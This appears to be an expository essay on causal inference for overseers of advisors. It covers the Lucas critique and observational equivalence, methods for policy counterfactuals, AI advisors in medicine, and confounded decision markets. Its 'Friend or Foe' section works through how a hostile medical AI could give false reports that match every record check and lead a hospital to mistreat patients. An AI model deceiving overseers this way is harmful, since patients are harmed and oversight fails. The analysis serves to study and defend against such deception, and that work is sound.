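yₜ = Σ aᵢ mₜ₋ᵢ + Σ bᵢ yₜ₋ᵢ + uₜ

yₜ = Σ αᵢ (mₜ₋ᵢ − Eₜ₋ᵢ₋₁mₜ₋ᵢ) + Σ βᵢ yₜ₋ᵢ + uₜ

Here Eₜ₋ᵢ₋₁mₜ₋ᵢ is the best linear forecast of money in period t−i, made one period earlier. The sums over money in the last two equations include the current period, and all the other sums start one period back. For almost any two series, not just money and output, that settle into a stable statistical pattern under one regime, there is an equation of the second kind and one of the third kind with exactly the same errors. Sargent concludes that data from one regime can never show which equation, one of these two or some other, is invariant.

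### Tests across a change of regime

A change of regime can distinguish the models if people know about it. Suppose the bank had moved from g = −0.3 to g = −0.6, and an economist fitted each model's equation separately to the two periods. If Model A is invariant, its coefficient on last quarter's output stays at 1.1 and Model B's falls from 0.8 to 0.5. If Model B is invariant, its coefficient stays at 0.8 and Model A's rises from 1.1 to 1.4.

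Neftci and Sargent (1975), in *A little bit of evidence on the natural rate hypothesis*, ran this kind of test on US data. (The natural rate hypothesis is the claim that expected inflation doesn't affect unemployment, which agrees with Model B.) Sargent reports that they used quarterly postwar figures for money and real national product, and found that the rule for money had changed in 1965. They also found a change after 1929 in monthly figures for money and industrial production from 1919 to 1940. The significance levels below give the probability of a shift in the coefficients at least as large as the one observed if the equation had stayed the same.

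| Change of regime | Equation with all money (A) | Equation with surprises only (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 0.002 | 0.062 |
| After 1929 | 0.008 | 0.076 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the tests reject the invariance of A's equation at both changes, but don't reject the invariance of B's at either. B passed only narrowly each time, though. If we treat the two tests as independent and combine them by Fisher's method, the combined p-value is 0.03 for B, which is below the threshold, and 0.0002 for A. The evidence against A is stronger, but these results give an overseer little reason to trust B.

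Sargent called the evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular", though more favorable to B than to A. It came from two changes in one country, and he pointed out that neither equation was necessarily invariant. The economy also changed in other ways at those dates. After 1929 American banks failed in large numbers, which could have altered the relationship between money and output regardless of what people expected of policy. Lucas had instead compared countries with different policies, but Sargent considered those results tentative too, because the data were limited and many rival theories could probably explain them.

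Later work was less favourable to models like B. Boschen and Grossman tested models in which money affects output because people have incomplete information about the money supply, and reported strong evidence against them. In 1982 M. Hashem Pesaran built a Keynesian model of unemployment and tested it against a leading surprise-money model. The tests rejected the surprise-money model but not the Keynesian one, though other economists disputed his findings. These results don't show that Model A is right, because people's behaviour could depend on the regime in a way that neither model captures. For instance, wages and prices may take time to adjust even to changes that everybody expects.

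The critique's practical importance is harder to establish. Lucas and Sargent pointed to the 1970s, when American inflation passed 10 per cent during a deep recession, although large deficits and fast money growth were supposed to keep unemployment low. Sargent added that the existing models hadn't performed well when regimes changed. But oil prices had also risen sharply, and Keynesian economists who looked for changes in behaviour caused by new policies generally concluded that these weren't the main explanation for what happened in the 1970s.

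A test may also find no change in an equation because it is too weak to detect one. Suppose Model B is true, the two kinds of shock are equally large, and we have ten years of quarterly data on each side of a change. If g moves from −0.3 to −0.4, the coefficient in Model A's equation should rise by 0.1. The standard error of the estimated rise is about 0.12, so we would usually miss it. If g instead moves to −1.1, the coefficient should rise by 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.2, and we would almost certainly detect it. Economists can therefore find an equation stable through decades of small adjustments and still be badly wrong about the effects of a major reform.

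### Prior knowledge and ordinary policy changes

Bennett McCallum (1979), in *On the Observational Inequivalence of Classical and Keynesian Models*, disputed Sargent's conclusion that a single regime leaves the question open. Weber (1981), in *Prior Information and the Observational Equivalence Problem*, examined what prior knowledge can contribute. In the small example, the equivalence depends on both advisors being free to put anything in their equations. An additional assumption can remove that freedom, as the assumption about rainfall did in Koopmans's crop market.

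Suppose the bank also responded to its gold reserves, z, so that its rule was

mₜ = −0.3yₜ₋₁ + 0.5zₜ₋₁ + eₜ

and suppose both advisors accept that reserves affect output only through the bank's policy. If Model B is right, people expected the extra money that followed a rise in reserves, so it had no effect. Rewriting Model B in terms of actual money gives

yₜ = mₜ + 1.1yₜ₋₁ − 0.5zₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Model A has no such term for reserves. With enough data, an economist could tell whether the coefficient on reserves is −0.5 or zero without waiting for a new regime. But as with rainfall, the records can't confirm the assumption, because Model A with an added direct effect of −0.5 for reserves fits as well as Model B.

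In *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980), Christopher Sims accepted Lucas's argument about choosing between rules but thought it applied to only a small part of what policymakers do. Most of the time they are trying to carry out an existing policy, such as keeping prices stable, and want to know which setting of the money supply or interest rate will do that best this quarter. They can find out by comparing projections from a model fitted to past data, because the public already expects them to behave this way. Sims gives the example of an excise tax. To predict the effect of the first such tax in a market, an economist needs to estimate supply and demand separately. But if the tax already exists and has gone up and down for reasons unrelated to the market, past data on the tax and sales are enough to predict the effect of another change.

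Sims's argument fits the two models well, since they agree about the effect of any single surprise. It works only if the public keeps expecting the old rule and some past movements in policy weren't responses to the economy. The first condition won't hold for long if a bank keeps acting in the same new direction. If it adds 1.6 points of extra money every time output is 2 per cent below normal, people will start to expect the extra money, and the bank will have changed its rule without announcing it.

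### Announcements as experiments

The bank can separate the models without a new regime by announcing a change for a single quarter. Suppose again that output is 2 per cent below normal, and the bank announces that next quarter it will add 1.6 points more money than its rule requires. According to Model A, output will return to normal. According to Model B, the extra money will have no effect because people will expect it, and output will be 1.6 per cent below normal. Sargent's equivalence still holds for records of money and output alone, but the overseer now also has records of announcements.

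McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, turn this idea into a general method for evaluating new policy rules. They use two kinds of departure from a bank's existing rule: surprises that take effect immediately, and news that the bank will depart from its rule at some later date. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how the economy responds to some event, such as a jump in oil prices, under the existing rule.
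2. Estimate how it responds to several policy shocks that imply different future paths for interest rates.
3. Find the combination of those shocks, all arriving at the same time as the event, that makes interest rates follow the new rule both now and in people's expectations of the future.
4. Add the effects of that combination to the effects of the event.

For a rule that sets the interest rate i at φ times inflation π, the third step means finding the shocks ν that solve

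i + Θᵢν = φ(π + Θ_πν)

Here i and π are the paths of interest rates and inflation after the event under the old rule, and Θᵢ and Θ_π contain the estimated effects of the shocks on those paths. Nobody has to know the equations that govern people's behaviour, or even the old rule.

An older method, by Sims and Tao Zha, uses a single kind of shock and applies another surprise every quarter to keep policy on the new rule. In the small example, it would surprise people with the extra 1.6 points and predict that output returns to normal, even if Model B is true. McKay and Wolf avoid this error by applying all the shocks at the start, so people in the calculation expect the new rule from then on.

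The method rests on two main assumptions. First, the economy must respond in proportion to the size of a shock, so the method is suitable for comparing ways of smoothing booms and slumps, but not for assessing a permanent change in the inflation target. Second, policy must affect people only through the present and expected path of the interest rate, whether that path comes from a rule or from departures from it. McKay and Wolf show that many widely used economic models satisfy both assumptions. Models A and B, as written, also satisfy them.

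Lucas's explanation of why surprises matter does not satisfy the second assumption. In his account, a seller who sees a higher price can't tell whether his product has become more valuable or all prices have gone up. How much he responds depends on how often each has happened in the past. If a new rule makes the general price level more volatile, sellers will respond less to a given price rise, so the coefficient of 1 in Model B would change. McKay and Wolf name models of this kind, in which policymakers and the public have different information, as the most important exception to their result. So an overseer who takes Lucas's original theory seriously can't use the method to avoid his critique.

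The method also needs, in principle, a separate policy shock for every future quarter, but economists have reliable estimates for only a few. McKay and Wolf therefore choose the combination of available shocks that comes closest to the new rule. They applied the method to a shock that makes investment goods more expensive to produce. They used two well-known series of American monetary policy shocks, one with short-lived effects on interest rates and one with more gradual effects. With just these two, they could closely reproduce a rule that targets total spending in the economy and come fairly close to one that responds to both inflation and output. They couldn't reproduce a policy of holding the interest rate fixed, because rates in their best approximation still fell too much.

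An overseer can measure this error before relying on the answer, since it is the gap between what the new rule requires and what the available shocks can produce. It's harder to check whether the shocks are purely changes in policy. If a central bank announces lower rates because it has private information that a recession is coming, people may respond to the bad news as well as to the lower rates.

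### Choosing between advisors trained on one regime

Suppose a central bank consults two AI systems trained on thirty years of data from a single regime. Holding back the last five years to test them would not help the bank choose between A and B. Data from before the regime began, or from countries with different rules, would be more useful even if they are older or less accurate. Forecasters who discard old data to improve next quarter's forecast may lose their only evidence of a regime change. The bank could also ask each advisor to predict the effects of past announcements, as long as the advisor didn't see the results in training.

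The bank should tell the advisors whether it is considering a one-off move or a new rule, and whether the public will know. If it asks only what would happen if money were 1.6 points higher, A and B can give the same answer and both be right. An advisor that recommends a new rule should state which of its equations it expects to survive the change, and why. (If many firms read the advisor's forecasts, publishing them may change what people expect as well.)

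The bank may be able to act without knowing which advisor is right. In the small example, a strong policy response reduces the variance of output by 64 per cent if A is right and does no harm to output if B is right. A bank that cares only about output should therefore follow A's advice even if it thinks B is probably right. Sargent thought that anyone who wants policy to respond to the economy should first have a model that works better than one in which such responses are useless, but in this example the burden of proof should not fall on those who favour a response.

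The choice is less obvious if swings in money are harmful in themselves, for instance because they make prices unstable. If B is right, moving from g = −0.3 to g = −1.1 makes the variance of the bank's planned changes in money more than 13 times as large, with no benefit. The bank would have to weigh that harm against the chance that A is right.

Openly adopting the new rule would also produce the evidence the old records lack. Model A predicts that none of a quarter's output shortfall will carry over to the next quarter, while Model B predicts that 80 per cent will. Five years of quarterly data would estimate that share with a standard error of roughly 0.2 or less, small enough to tell the models apart. The five years should start only once people believe the bank will keep to the rule, because until then Model B also predicts that the policy will work.

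## A medical AI that passes every check

Besides requiring accurate forecasts, a hospital could reject any AI advice that contradicts its records, or accept only an AI that is right about every treatment tested in trials. Two mathematical models from 2025 represent these safeguards. In one, the AI may be trying to harm patients, and the hospital checks what it reports against historical data. In the other, the AI wants patients to recover and knows exactly what each tested treatment does. In both models, the AI can pass every check and still recommend the wrong treatment.

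### A false report that matches the records

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a hospital that knows how often a risky treatment works but not which patients it works for. Their example is cardiac ablation, a treatment for irregular heartbeat that doctors now recommend based on age and a few other measurements. The hospital scores +1 for each patient it treats successfully, −1 for each it treats unsuccessfully and 0 for each it leaves untreated, so it treats anyone whose chance of success is at least one half.

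Suppose the treatment works for 40 patients in every 100. Without further information, the hospital treats nobody and scores 0. It then tells the AI about an attribute that 40 of the 100 patients have, and asks how the need for treatment depends on it. In fact, the patients with the attribute are exactly the ones who need treatment. A hostile AI that knows this can report the opposite:

| Group | Patients | Need treatment (truth) | Need treatment (AI's report) |
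|---|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Lacks the attribute | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 40 |

According to the report, two thirds of the 60 patients without the attribute need treatment, so the hospital treats all of them. None of them benefits, and the hospital scores −60. With an honest report, it would have scored +40. The hospital can't detect the lie from its records, because both reports are consistent with the total of 40.

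Fudenberg and Liang call a report admissible if it agrees with everything the hospital knows. Let X₀ stand for the attributes already in the historical data, such as age group, and X₁ for the new attribute. Let Y be 1 if a patient needs treatment and 0 otherwise. An admissible report P satisfies two conditions:

P(x₀, x₁) = μ(x₀, x₁)

P(Y=1 | x₀) = p(x₀)

Here μ gives the known share of patients with each combination of attributes, and p(x₀) is the known success rate in each group that the historical data distinguish. The true distribution, P*, also satisfies both conditions, and the hospital knows nothing more about it.

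If the hospital acts on the report P when the truth is P*, its average score per patient is U(P, P*). The worst-case payoff is the lowest value of U over all admissible P and P*, which occurs when the AI is hostile and the true distribution lets it do the most harm. The best-case payoff is the highest value, which occurs when the AI is honest and the true distribution is the most useful one. For the attribute in the table, the two payoffs are −0.6 and +0.4.

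### Revealing only rare attributes

The hospital in this model can protect itself only by choosing which attributes to reveal. Suppose the treatment works for 30 patients in 100, and the hospital reveals an attribute that only 10 of them have. The AI can persuade the hospital to treat those 10, whether or not the treatment works for them. To get the other 90 treated, the AI would have to report that the treatment works for at least 45 of them, and the hospital knows that it works for only 30 patients in total. The AI can therefore do at most 10 points of harm or good.

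Each choice of attributes gives a worst-case and a best-case payoff. A pair of payoffs is on the efficient frontier if no other choice, or lottery between choices, would improve one payoff without lowering the other. If the treatment works for less than a third of patients, the frontier is a straight line, along which each extra point of possible benefit adds one point of possible harm.

At a success rate of 40 per cent, the frontier bends, because the AI can mislead the hospital about either group once the attribute is common enough. The payoffs per 100 patients are:

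| What the hospital reveals | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| An attribute that 10 patients have | −10 | +10 |
| An attribute that just under 20 have | about −20 | about +20 |
| An attribute that 40 patients have | −60 | +40 |

The limit is just under 20 because, if exactly 20 patients had the attribute, the AI could report that 40 of the other 80 need treatment. That is half of them, so the hospital would treat all 80. Going from just under 20 patients to 40 adds 20 points of possible benefit and 40 points of possible harm.

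Suppose the hospital gives the worst case a probability of α and the best case 1 − α. It should reveal the 40-patient attribute if α is below 1/3, an attribute that just under 20 patients have if α is between 1/3 and 1/2, and nothing if α is above 1/2.

These thresholds are too high if α is the probability that the AI is hostile, because they assume that an honest AI always receives a perfectly informative attribute. Suppose instead that the 40-patient attribute has a one in ten chance of identifying exactly the patients who need treatment, and is otherwise unrelated to need. On average, an honest AI would then gain the hospital only 4 points per 100 patients, while a hostile AI would make it lose 16.8. The loss is larger because even when the attribute is unrelated to need, a hostile AI could get the hospital to treat the 60 patients who lack it, of whom 24 would benefit and 36 would not.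 Revealing the attribute would be better than revealing nothing only if the chance of hostility were below 19 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a perfectly informative attribute.

### Missing detail and confounding

Here the hospital lacks detail about who needs treatment. How often the treatment works overall is not in doubt, and no hidden factor distorts that figure. The drug that looked helpful in the records posed a different problem, confounding, which more records of the same variables could not have solved.

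A hospital that lacks only detailed data can collect it. If the AI's report were true and doctors treated five of the 60 patients who lack the attribute, the chance that all five treatments would fail would be (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4 per cent, so five failures would be strong evidence that the report is false. The model leaves out such learning because the hospital decides only once. In practice, the hospital would soon notice that the treatment was helping nobody, unless the benefits take years to appear.

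In a revised version of *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) drop the report. The hospital instead decides what share of each group to treat, and the AI chooses the patients. It is easier to check how many people doctors treated than whether they treated the right ones. In the 40/60 example, a quota of 40 patients limits the harm to 40 points instead of 60, and an honest AI can still gain 40.

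The revised model also lets the hospital limit how much the AI's information could reveal about any patient. Suppose the treatment works for 300 patients in 1,000, and the hospital chooses information that can never put a patient's chance of success below 20 per cent. At most 125 patients can then be certain to benefit, since 125 successes plus 20 per cent of the other 875 makes 300. With a quota of 125, an honest AI could gain 125 points. At worst, a hostile AI could choose 125 patients with a 20 per cent chance, of whom 25 would benefit and 100 would not, for a loss of 75 points. This is better than risking one point of harm for each point of benefit. For treatments that usually fail, Fudenberg and Liang therefore recommend letting the information prove that a patient needs treatment, but limiting how far it can prove that a patient doesn't.

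It isn't clear how a hospital would find such information. To know that no patient's chance is below 20 per cent, the hospital must already know something about how the new attributes relate to success. If it is wrong about that, it may accept more risk than it intended.

### How hostile the AI has to be

The AI in both versions knows the true distribution and either shares the hospital's aim completely or wants the exact opposite. Few real systems are likely to fit either description. The worst-case payoff is still useful, because an AI that has other motives or makes mistakes can't leave the hospital with a lower payoff as long as its report is admissible. But a hospital that treats every imperfect AI as hostile may turn away some that would help.

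Suppose a company that profits from each treatment built the AI. In the 40/60 example, the AI would report that two thirds of the larger group need treatment, whether or not this were true, because that gets the most people treated. The result for the hospital would depend mostly on how the attribute relates to need. The hospital would gain 20 points if the report happened to be true, lose 12 if the attribute were useless, and lose 60 only if all the need were in the smaller group.

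*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann et al., 2026) analyses AI systems whose values only partly match those of their users. Trusting an AI with every kind of problem requires almost perfect agreement about values and complete trust in its judgement. Using it for one kind of problem can be sensible even if its values differ considerably, because it may be more accurate or make better options available. For example, a hospital can use a sales-minded AI to choose patients within a fixed quota, so that the AI cannot increase the number of treatments.

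### Two tested treatments and an untested combination

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Its goal is for as many patients as possible to recover, and it has no hostile motive. It has exact information about how each treatment affects recovery and blood pressure. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Which treatment will the AI choose for them?

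Bellot and colleagues assume that a structural causal model describes how the AI makes decisions. They call the AI grounded if this internal model gives the correct probabilities for all the recorded variables after every decision the AI could take. Let Z be 1 if a patient's blood pressure is at the level that the second drug would produce, and let Y be 1 if the patient recovers. Writing P̂ for the AI's own probabilities, grounding means that

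P̂(z, y | do(d)) = P(z, y | do(d))

for both treatments d. This is a much stricter test than fitting a hospital's records, because the AI must also be right about what randomized trials of the two treatments would find.

In their example, patients come in five equally common types, and nobody can observe which type a patient is. The table shows which treatment leads each type to recover, first without the second drug and then with it, according to two possible internal models.

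| Type | Z without the second drug | Recovers without it | Recovers with it, model 1 | Recovers with it, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | on 1 only | on 1 only | on 1 only |
| 2 | 0 | on 1 only | on neither | on 0 only |
| 3 | 0 | on 0 only | on 1 only | on 0 only |
| 4 | 1 | on both | on both | on both |
| 5 | 0 | on neither | on 1 only | on 0 only |

Without the second drug, 60 per cent of patients recover on treatment 1 and 40 per cent on treatment 0. Both models predict these rates and agree about how each type responds to each treatment. An AI with either model is therefore grounded and would choose treatment 1.

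With the second drug, the models disagree:

| | Recovery on treatment 0 | Recovery on treatment 1 | Advantage of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

An AI with model 1 would keep choosing treatment 1, while an AI with model 2 would switch to treatment 0. If model 1 is true and the AI has model 2, only 20 per cent of these patients will recover, instead of the 80 per cent who could have.

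All the disagreement comes from types 2, 3 and 5, because the second drug changes their blood pressure. Types 1 and 4 already have the blood pressure that the drug would produce, so their trial results still hold. (This assumes that the second drug affects recovery only through blood pressure.)

The trials don't settle the matter because they randomized the treatments but not blood pressure. A patient's type affects both blood pressure and recovery, so it confounds the two. Randomizing the treatment gives each trial group the same mix of types, but patients with different blood pressure still differ in type. On treatment 1, for instance, everyone with Z = 1 recovered, against a third of the rest. On treatment 0, half of those with Z = 1 recovered. An advisor who read these figures as effects of blood pressure would agree with every trial result, and would predict that with the second drug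 100 per cent of patients recover on treatment 1 and 50 per cent on treatment 0, an advantage of +0.5 for treatment 1.

### What the trials rule out

The trials set some limits on the AI's choice. On treatment 1, 40 per cent of patients have Z = 1 and recover, and they would still recover with the second drug. The trials don't show whether the 60 per cent with other blood pressure would recover, so the recovery rate could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1. On treatment 0, 20 per cent have Z = 1 and recover, so the rate is between 0.2 and 0.8. Treatment 1's advantage is therefore between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Model 2 is at the lower end of this range.

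Bellot and colleagues call an AI weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one of its possible decisions. The observer can rule out a decision only if some other decision is better according to every internal model that agrees with the tests. If only one decision remains, the AI is strongly predictable. With two treatments, ruling out one leaves only the other, so the two definitions are equivalent.

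Their first theorem gives the exact condition for a grounded AI when an intervention fixes a variable at a known value. If the AI has no further information about the patient, an observer can rule out treatment 0 exactly when

P(Z=1, Y=1 | do(1)) − [P(Z=1, Y=1 | do(0)) + P(Z=0 | do(0))] > 0

The first term is the lowest possible recovery rate on treatment 1, and the bracketed sum is the highest possible rate on treatment 0. In the example the left-hand side is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. Swapping the treatments gives −0.8, so the observer can't rule out treatment 1 either.

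These bounds resemble the no-assumption bounds on the drug that looked helpful, but the unknown part now consists of patients whose blood pressure would change. Suppose a share s of patients would have Z = 1 on either treatment, and that treatment 1 raises their recovery rate by a. The condition then becomes

s × a > 1 − s

In the example, a is 0.5 and s is 0.4. The observer could predict the AI's choice if more than two thirds of patients already had the blood pressure that the second drug produces. If treatment 1 raised those patients' recovery rate by only 20 points, they would have to make up more than 83 per cent of all patients.

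A trial that gave patients the second drug along with each treatment would show which treatment is better. If some patients can't wait for the trial, the hospital still has a reason to prefer treatment 1, because the range runs from −0.4 to +0.8. Choosing treatment 1 when treatment 0 is better would mean at most 40 fewer recoveries per 100 patients, while the opposite mistake could mean 80 fewer.

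Tests that fixed only blood pressure could also narrow the range for a new drug that fixed both blood pressure and heart rate. But Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour rules out no decision if the AI is told that blood pressure will work differently in a new hospital, but not how. Knowing how common each blood pressure level is in the new hospital helps a little. If 90 per cent of patients there have Z = 1, compared with 40 per cent in the tests, one formula shows that the advantage of treatment 1 for patients with Z = 1 is at least −0.55, though the data may support a higher minimum.

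Trials cannot settle some questions about the AI's reasoning. Under one definition of fairness, the AI is fair if it would expect the same result for a patient had that patient belonged to a different group, such as another race. Whatever the AI does, the difference between the two expected results could lie anywhere in a range of width one that includes zero. So nobody could prove from the AI's behaviour that it intends to be unfair in this sense, or that it is close to being fair.

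### Relaxing the assumptions

No real AI knows the exact effect of every treatment. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the AI's probabilities to be off by up to ten percentage points, the lower bound on treatment 1's advantage fell from −0.4 to about −0.55. The AI might also have learned a slightly different goal. If it counts at least 90 per cent of actual recoveries as successes, but might count anything else too, the bound falls to −0.64. If nobody knows how its goal relates to recovery, the bound is −1, and we can infer nothing about its choice from the tests.

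Each of these changes makes the AI harder to predict, so the warning that tests may not determine its choice also applies to less competent AIs. Relying on the theorem when it rules out a decision is riskier, because the AI might be less accurate than the theorem assumes or have a different goal.

Assuming that the AI has a single, fixed causal model is also a strong simplification. If a language model recommends treatment 1, and then treatment 0 when a doctor asks the same question in different words, no single causal model describes its choices. An AI that keeps learning may revise its causal model after seeing a few patients on the second drug. This could correct its mistake, but its earlier behaviour would then be a poorer guide to what it will do.

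### Agents that adapt to many changes

A hospital might have more confidence in an AI that had already coped with many changes of this kind. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that an AI that adapts to enough of them must have learned a causal model of its environment. Their proof applies to an AI that makes the best choice after interventions on any variable, and after random mixtures of such interventions. In almost all environments, anyone who knows that AI's goal can work out from its choices the causal relations among all the variables that affect the goal. If the choices are only nearly the best, the recovered model is approximate, with an error roughly proportional to how far the choices fall short.

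The proof looks for points at which the best choice changes, and the medical AI can illustrate the idea. Suppose a random share m of patients takes the second drug, and the AI must choose one treatment for everyone without knowing who takes it. Treatment 1 has an advantage of 0.2 for patients who don't take the drug. In model 2, it has an advantage of −0.4 for those who do, so its average advantage is

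0.2(1 − m) − 0.4m = 0.2 − 0.6m

This reaches zero when m is 1/3. An AI with model 2 would switch to treatment 0 once more than a third of patients took the second drug, while an AI with model 1 would never switch. An observer who saw the switch at one third could calculate the figure of −0.4 from it.

Richens and Everitt compare the AI to a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor has to judge which patients are most at risk without experimenting on them first. To do this well in every such ward, a doctor or an AI must know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

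The theorem assumes an AI that chooses well under the new conditions. The hospital has seen its own AI choose only under the old ones, so it can't use the theorem to determine whether that AI has the right model. But the theorem shows that better training can't make up for the missing experiment. If the training data fit both model 1 and model 2, no method can guarantee from those data alone that the AI will choose well for patients on the second drug. A developer who promises this must be relying on additional data or assumptions, and the hospital should ask what they are.

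The original proof covers only tasks in which the AI's decision doesn't alter the environment that determines its success, such as sorting patients by risk. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to tasks in which the decision does alter that environment, such as choosing a treatment that works by lowering blood pressure.

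An AI that pursues many different goals in the same environment needs less causal knowledge. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can carry out sequences of up to n steps and whose chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From its choices, an observer can recover the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

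√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a true probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent with n = 51, the error is at most 0.1. But these probabilities describe what follows the agent's own actions. If blood pressure and the disease change in the same time step, the probabilities may not determine which affects the other. An AI could therefore pursue any goal with the treatments it has and still be wrong about a drug that acts directly on blood pressure. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that seeks only immediate results need not have learned these probabilities, so good one-off choices are weak evidence of a good model.

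These results suggest a way to find out what an AI believes. The hospital could ask the AI which treatment it would choose if 10, 30 or 50 per cent of patients took the second drug, and see whether its choice changes. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that proofs of this kind rely on telling the agent which task or environment it faces. An AI that has to infer this from its own experience keeps the information in its memory, and such questions may not reveal it.

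Even if the hospital learns that the AI has model 2, it doesn't know whether model 2 is true. It also needs to know what the AI is trying to achieve. Friedl and colleagues note that Richens and Everitt take the agent's goal as given, although an AI may have learned a different goal that led to the same choices during training. The hostile AI in the 40/60 example has a perfect model of who needs treatment and uses it to pick patients who don't need it.

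## Prediction markets and rival forecasters: paying for accuracy about actions

A hospital that distrusts its AI can limit what the AI learns, and may also be able to change the AI's goals. If an advisor's reward depends on accurate forecasts, even a selfish advisor may have a reason to be honest. The reward is money for traders in a betting market, and for an AI system it can be the score that its training maximizes. Accurate forecasts of tomorrow's weather are easy to reward because everyone finds out whether it rained. But an overseer finds out what an action causes only by taking it, which usually means giving up the alternatives.

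### Decision markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events. If a contract that pays $1 when a company's share price rises sells for 60 cents, the traders together give a rise a probability of about 60 per cent. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organizations use such markets to make decisions, as Hanson recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. A company that is thinking of dismissing its chief executive could open two markets in the same contract. The first would cancel all bets and refund the money unless the company dismissed the executive, and the second would do so unless it kept her. The company would then compare the prices. (Hanson calls government by decision markets futarchy.)

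Let x be the price of a $1 contract, a the action and y the event that people bet on. A trader who buys the contract expects a profit of

P(a) × [P(y | a) − x]

because the money comes back if the company doesn't take the action. Competition pushes the price towards the point where this profit is zero, which is x = P(y | a). The traders don't have to guess how likely the company is to act. But P(y | a) is the ordinary conditional probability, and the company needs P(y | do(a)).

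Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, gives an example in which the two differ. American voters fear a nuclear attack by North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, and open a market to find out whether the risk depends on electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush. There are seven equally likely states of the world:

| Kim | Winner | Nuclear attack | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in power | Clinton | Yes | 1 |
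| Stays in power | Clinton | No | 1 |
| Stays in power | Bush | Yes | 1 |
| Stays in power | Bush | No | 1 |
| Overthrown | Clinton | No | 1 |
| Overthrown | Bush | No | 2 |

By assumption, changing the winner would not change whether an attack happens in any of the seven states. The probability of an attack is therefore 2/7 after either do(Clinton) or do(Bush). But Clinton wins in three states, one of which has an attack, and Bush wins in four, one of which has an attack. Traders who know the whole table will price a bet on an attack at 33 cents if Clinton wins and 25 cents if Bush wins. Voters who mistake these prices for causal effects will elect Bush, even though this does not make an attack less likely. Kim's survival is a confounder, since it makes both an attack and a Clinton victory more likely.

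The back-door formula removes the error. If separate markets gave the risk for each candidate with Kim in power and with Kim overthrown, the price for both candidates would be 50 cents in the first case and zero in the second, and the weighted average for both would be 4/7 × 1/2 = 2/7. With ten yes-or-no confounders instead of one, voters would need 2,048 prices, and traders would have to agree on the list of confounders.

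Real markets leave the same doubt. In 2022 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, discussed a market that put the chance of a nuclear launch that year at 18 per cent if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Other prices implied a chance of 5.4 per cent if it didn't. Traders may have thought a no-fly zone would lead to fighting between NATO and Russian aircraft. They may also have thought that leaders bold enough to declare one would take other risks too.

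### Two coins and the timing of news

Anders_H suggested that voters could commit in advance to electing whichever candidate had the better price, so that only the market could influence the election. Dynomight later devised a case in which this isn't enough. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and a 41 per cent chance of always landing tails. Traders can buy contracts on either coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. When the markets close, the organizer flips the coin with the higher price and cancels all bets on the other. A day before the markets close, everyone learns which way coin B always lands.

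Someone who buys a contract on B for less than $1 before the announcement can't lose money. If B always lands heads, the contract's price rises, the organizer flips B and the buyer collects. If B always lands tails, the price falls, the organizer flips A instead and the buyer gets a refund. So traders should pay much more for B than for A, even though A is more likely to land heads.

Bolton Bailey set up this market on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that B's price soon reached 90 per cent, and that adding derivative markets on both coins did not correct it. The price would be a little below $1 if traders thought the organizer might end up flipping the wrong coin. If that happens with probability α whichever kind of coin B is, a contract on B is worth

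0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α]

which is 90 cents when α is about 14 per cent.

Dynomight also argued that no change in the payouts could solve the problem as long as the organizer refunds bets on a coin whose price ends up too low. Suppose two traders agree that a coin has an even chance of being flipped, and an 80 per cent chance of landing heads if it is. They disagree about the cases where its price is too low. The first thinks that it would land heads 40 per cent of the time if flipped in those cases, and the second thinks that it never would. Averaged over both cases, the first trader gives heads a probability of 60 per cent and the second 40 per cent. But both expect the same return from any contract that refunds their money when nobody flips the coin, so no such contract can reveal which trader holds which belief. The argument is correct, for the same reason that the hospital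 records could not show how untreated patients would have fared on the drug.

Hanson had listed this problem, which he calls decision selection bias, in his slides for *Conditional Markets*. He replies to Dynomight that it arises only when three things happen in a particular order. Traders set a price, then new information comes out, and then someone uses that information to decide. *Decision Selection Bias* applies this to the chief executive. In a simplified version, there are two equally likely situations:

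| Situation | Share price if dismissed | Share price if kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $110 | $80 |
| 2 | $100 | $120 |

The board knows which situation the company is in, but traders don't. On average, dismissing her leads to a price of $105 and keeping her leads to $100. But the board will dismiss her only in the first situation and keep her only in the second. The conditional markets will therefore trade at $110 for dismissing her and $120 for keeping her, which makes keeping her look better.

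If the board told the traders what it knew, or traded in the market itself, the prices would indicate the right choice in each situation. Hanson also recommends announcing a decision just before making it, so that traders don't have to worry about later news. If everything that influences the decision is already in the price, traders learn nothing new from the decision, and the conditional probability equals the effect.

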